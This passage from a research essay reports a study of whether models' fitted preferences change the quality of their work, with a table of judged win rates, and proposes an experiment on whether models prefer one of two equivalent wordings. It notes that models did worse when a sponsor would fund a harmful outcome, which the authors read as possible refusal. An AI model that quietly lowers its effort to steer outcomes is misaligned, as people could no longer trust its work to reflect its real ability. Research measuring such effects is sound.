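Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such evidence in the quality of models' work. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome sometimes came from the top third of the model's own ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. Other models judged the entries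 without being told which outcome each was written for.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The highly ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models directly to try hard improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't change the result.

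The models evidently processed the part about the sponsor, because they did worse when the money would go to something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in performance may be a form of refusal rather than a response to the models' own rankings.

This is good evidence that a coherent ranking need not motivate a model to work harder, but effort is only one kind of behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues' results on open-ended questions also suggest that fitted utilities carry over to other choices. So these rankings seem to be better at predicting what a model will choose or recommend than how well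 it will perform.

We know less about whether models prefer one wording to another. In the rewording experiments, a model saw one version of a decision and chose what to do or advise, but never had to choose between two descriptions of the same outcome. In the gain and loss experiment, logically equivalent prompts produced different advice more often than chance would explain. This could happen because the model takes the wording as a hint or hasn't connected the two versions, even if it doesn't value either sentence more than the other.

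To test whether a language model prefers one of two equivalent sentences, researchers could put both in one prompt, with a proof that they are equivalent, and allow "no preference" as an answer. The pairs could include "A" and "not not A", or "I swim" and "I swim and get cramp, or I swim and do not get cramp". The researchers would swap the order, repeat each question and tell the model that a coin toss had decided which wording came first. If the model kept choosing the same sentence, they could ask whether it would give up something else, such as part of a payment, to get that wording.
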